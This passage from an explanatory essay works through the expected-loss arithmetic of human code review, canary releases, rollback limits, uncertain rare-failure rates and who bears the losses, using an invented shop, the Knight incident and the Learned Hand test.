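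The 30% of faults that the reviewer catches is also an average over different kinds of fault. She might catch half of the mistakes within the orders service but only 5% of those that damage a program she has never heard of. At 5%, with the other figures unchanged, review would prevent only $10 or $1,000 of loss, and a failure would have to cost $500,000 before review paid for itself. The company would often gain more then by spending the $100 on finding out who uses the data.

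### How a canary release changes the calculation

A canary release reduces the loss from a failure instead of its probability. Suppose the company first sends 5% of its traffic to the new version, and that the damage is proportional to traffic. If someone notices the fault during the canary and rolls the change back, a $5 million failure costs $250,000. Suppose this happens with 80% of the faults, while the other 20% go unnoticed until the full release and cost the whole $5 million. The average loss per failure is then

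0.8 × $250,000 + 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $1.2 million.

The review now prevents $1,440 of expected loss instead of $6,000. For the $50,000 failure, the average loss falls to $12,000 and the benefit of review falls to about $14. A canary therefore makes it easier to justify releasing small changes without a reviewer, but changes that could cause expensive failures are still worth reviewing.

Most of the remaining $1.2 million comes from faults that nobody notices during the canary. Shrinking the canary from 5% of traffic to 1% would lower the average only to $1.04 million. Raising the share of faults noticed from 80% to 90% would lower it to $725,000. In the invented shop, showing the orders team how many orders fraud scoring holds would therefore help more than trying the new version on fewer customers.

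### What rollback can't restore

Rolling back a program doesn't undo what the new code has already done to data, or to people and companies outside.

| Change to the shop that goes wrong | Does a canary limit the damage? | What is left after rollback | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout for the order page | Yes | Almost nothing | Nothing further needed |
| "amount" in cents | Yes, for new orders | Rows in two different units | Finding and converting the affected rows |
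| Deletion of old orders | Not if both versions share a database | Missing orders | A recent backup that works |
| Automatic refunds | Yes, because fewer go out | Money in other people's accounts | The recipients or their banks |

A canary may give no protection against a deletion. Even if the new version handles only 5% of customers, a single command from it can remove orders that belong to all of them. If that costs the full $5 million, the expected benefit of review is again $6,000, about four times as much as for a change that the canary can contain, even though the probability of a mistake is the same.

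Deleted data and sent payments also need different precautions. A backup from midnight can restore most of the orders deleted at three in the afternoon, but not those placed in the 15 hours in between, unless another system recorded them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to test their backups regularly and to check after a recovery that the data are consistent. A backup can't recover a refund sent to the wrong person, but the canary limits the number of wrong refunds, since only 5% of customers can receive one before someone stops the release.

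A team can often make a change more reversible before deciding who should approve it. The shop could hide old orders for 30 days before deleting them, or hold refunds for a day before sending them. An automated check or a complaint could then reveal a fault while the shop can still repair it. But customers would wait longer for their money, and the shop may have a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. Still, for many changes, such a delay would protect customers better than a quick human approval.

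Rollback is also a change that can go wrong. While trying to stop the flood of orders, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old function then became active on those servers too, which made the problem worse. A company that relies on rollback to justify less review should have tested the rollback with the old and new versions running side by side.

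### Probabilities for rare failures

The formula works best for common, minor failures, because a company has plenty of data on them. For rare, serious failures, especially those that spread from one system to another, the most important figures are the least certain. Risk scores such as Meta's can rank changes, but a ranking doesn't give an accurate probability of failure for each change.

Suppose the company has released 1,000 changes after its automated checks, without a single $5 million failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, a run like this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the company can't rule out an expected loss of up to about $15,000 per change. If a reviewer catches 30% of the remaining faults, a $100 review is worth its cost when more than one change in 15,000 would cause such a failure. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower than that, the company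 would need about 45,000 changes without a failure. Its systems and models would probably have changed several times by then, and the old record might no longer apply.

With so little evidence, the company may not know whether the failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but it usually knows whether a change deletes data or sends money. Reversibility is therefore a more dependable criterion than predicted probability, although judging it also requires knowing where the data go. The orders team would have classified the switch to cents as reversible if it had considered only its own code.

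The assumption that automated checks stop 80% of harmful changes is also doubtful when the same model writes the code and the checks. Both can follow from one misreading of the request, as with the Symbolicator task in WideSWE. If the checks stop only 40% of harmful changes, 12 out of 1,000 remain instead of four, and the expected benefit of review triples to $180 for the cheap failure and $18,000 for the expensive one. The review that seemed wasteful at $50,000 would now be worth its cost. Before reducing human review, a company could test the checks on changes that caused incidents or on faults that another team has planted, because the number of passing tests doesn't show how many harmful changes the checks miss.

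### Who bears the loss

Even with accurate figures, the calculation depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a $50,000 failure costs the shop $10,000 in refunds and costs its customers the other $40,000 in overdraft fees and missed payments. If the shop counts only its own share, the review seems to prevent $12 of loss. With the same split, the shop would review a change only if a failure would cost at least about $417,000 in total.

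Counting everybody's losses corrects this error but doesn't settle who should pay for the harm that remains. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. By this test, the shop may skip a $100 review that prevents $60 of expected loss, but not one that prevents $6,000. Skipping the first review is sensible, but a customer may still have to pay for a risk she didn't choose. For the kinds of damage it covers, the Product Liability Directive requires a manufacturer to compensate people even if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the defect. The directive justifies this as a fair division of the risks of modern technology.

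Expected loss is also the same whether a thousand customers lose $50 each or one customer loses $50,000. A $50 loss would be an annoyance, but a customer who loses $50,000 might lose her home. Compensation can make up for some losses, but it may come too late for somebody who can't pay this month's rent, and it can't reverse an injury.

The people affected have rarely agreed to the risk. Customers in a canary usually don't know they are in one, and the invoicing team may not know that the orders team is releasing anything. A company can ask the invoicing team in advance which kinds of change need its consent. It can't realistically ask every customer, but it can limit what any one of them might lose. For example, the shop could have a person check every invoice that is more than ten times a customer's usual amount before sending it, even if the checks cost more than they are expected to save.
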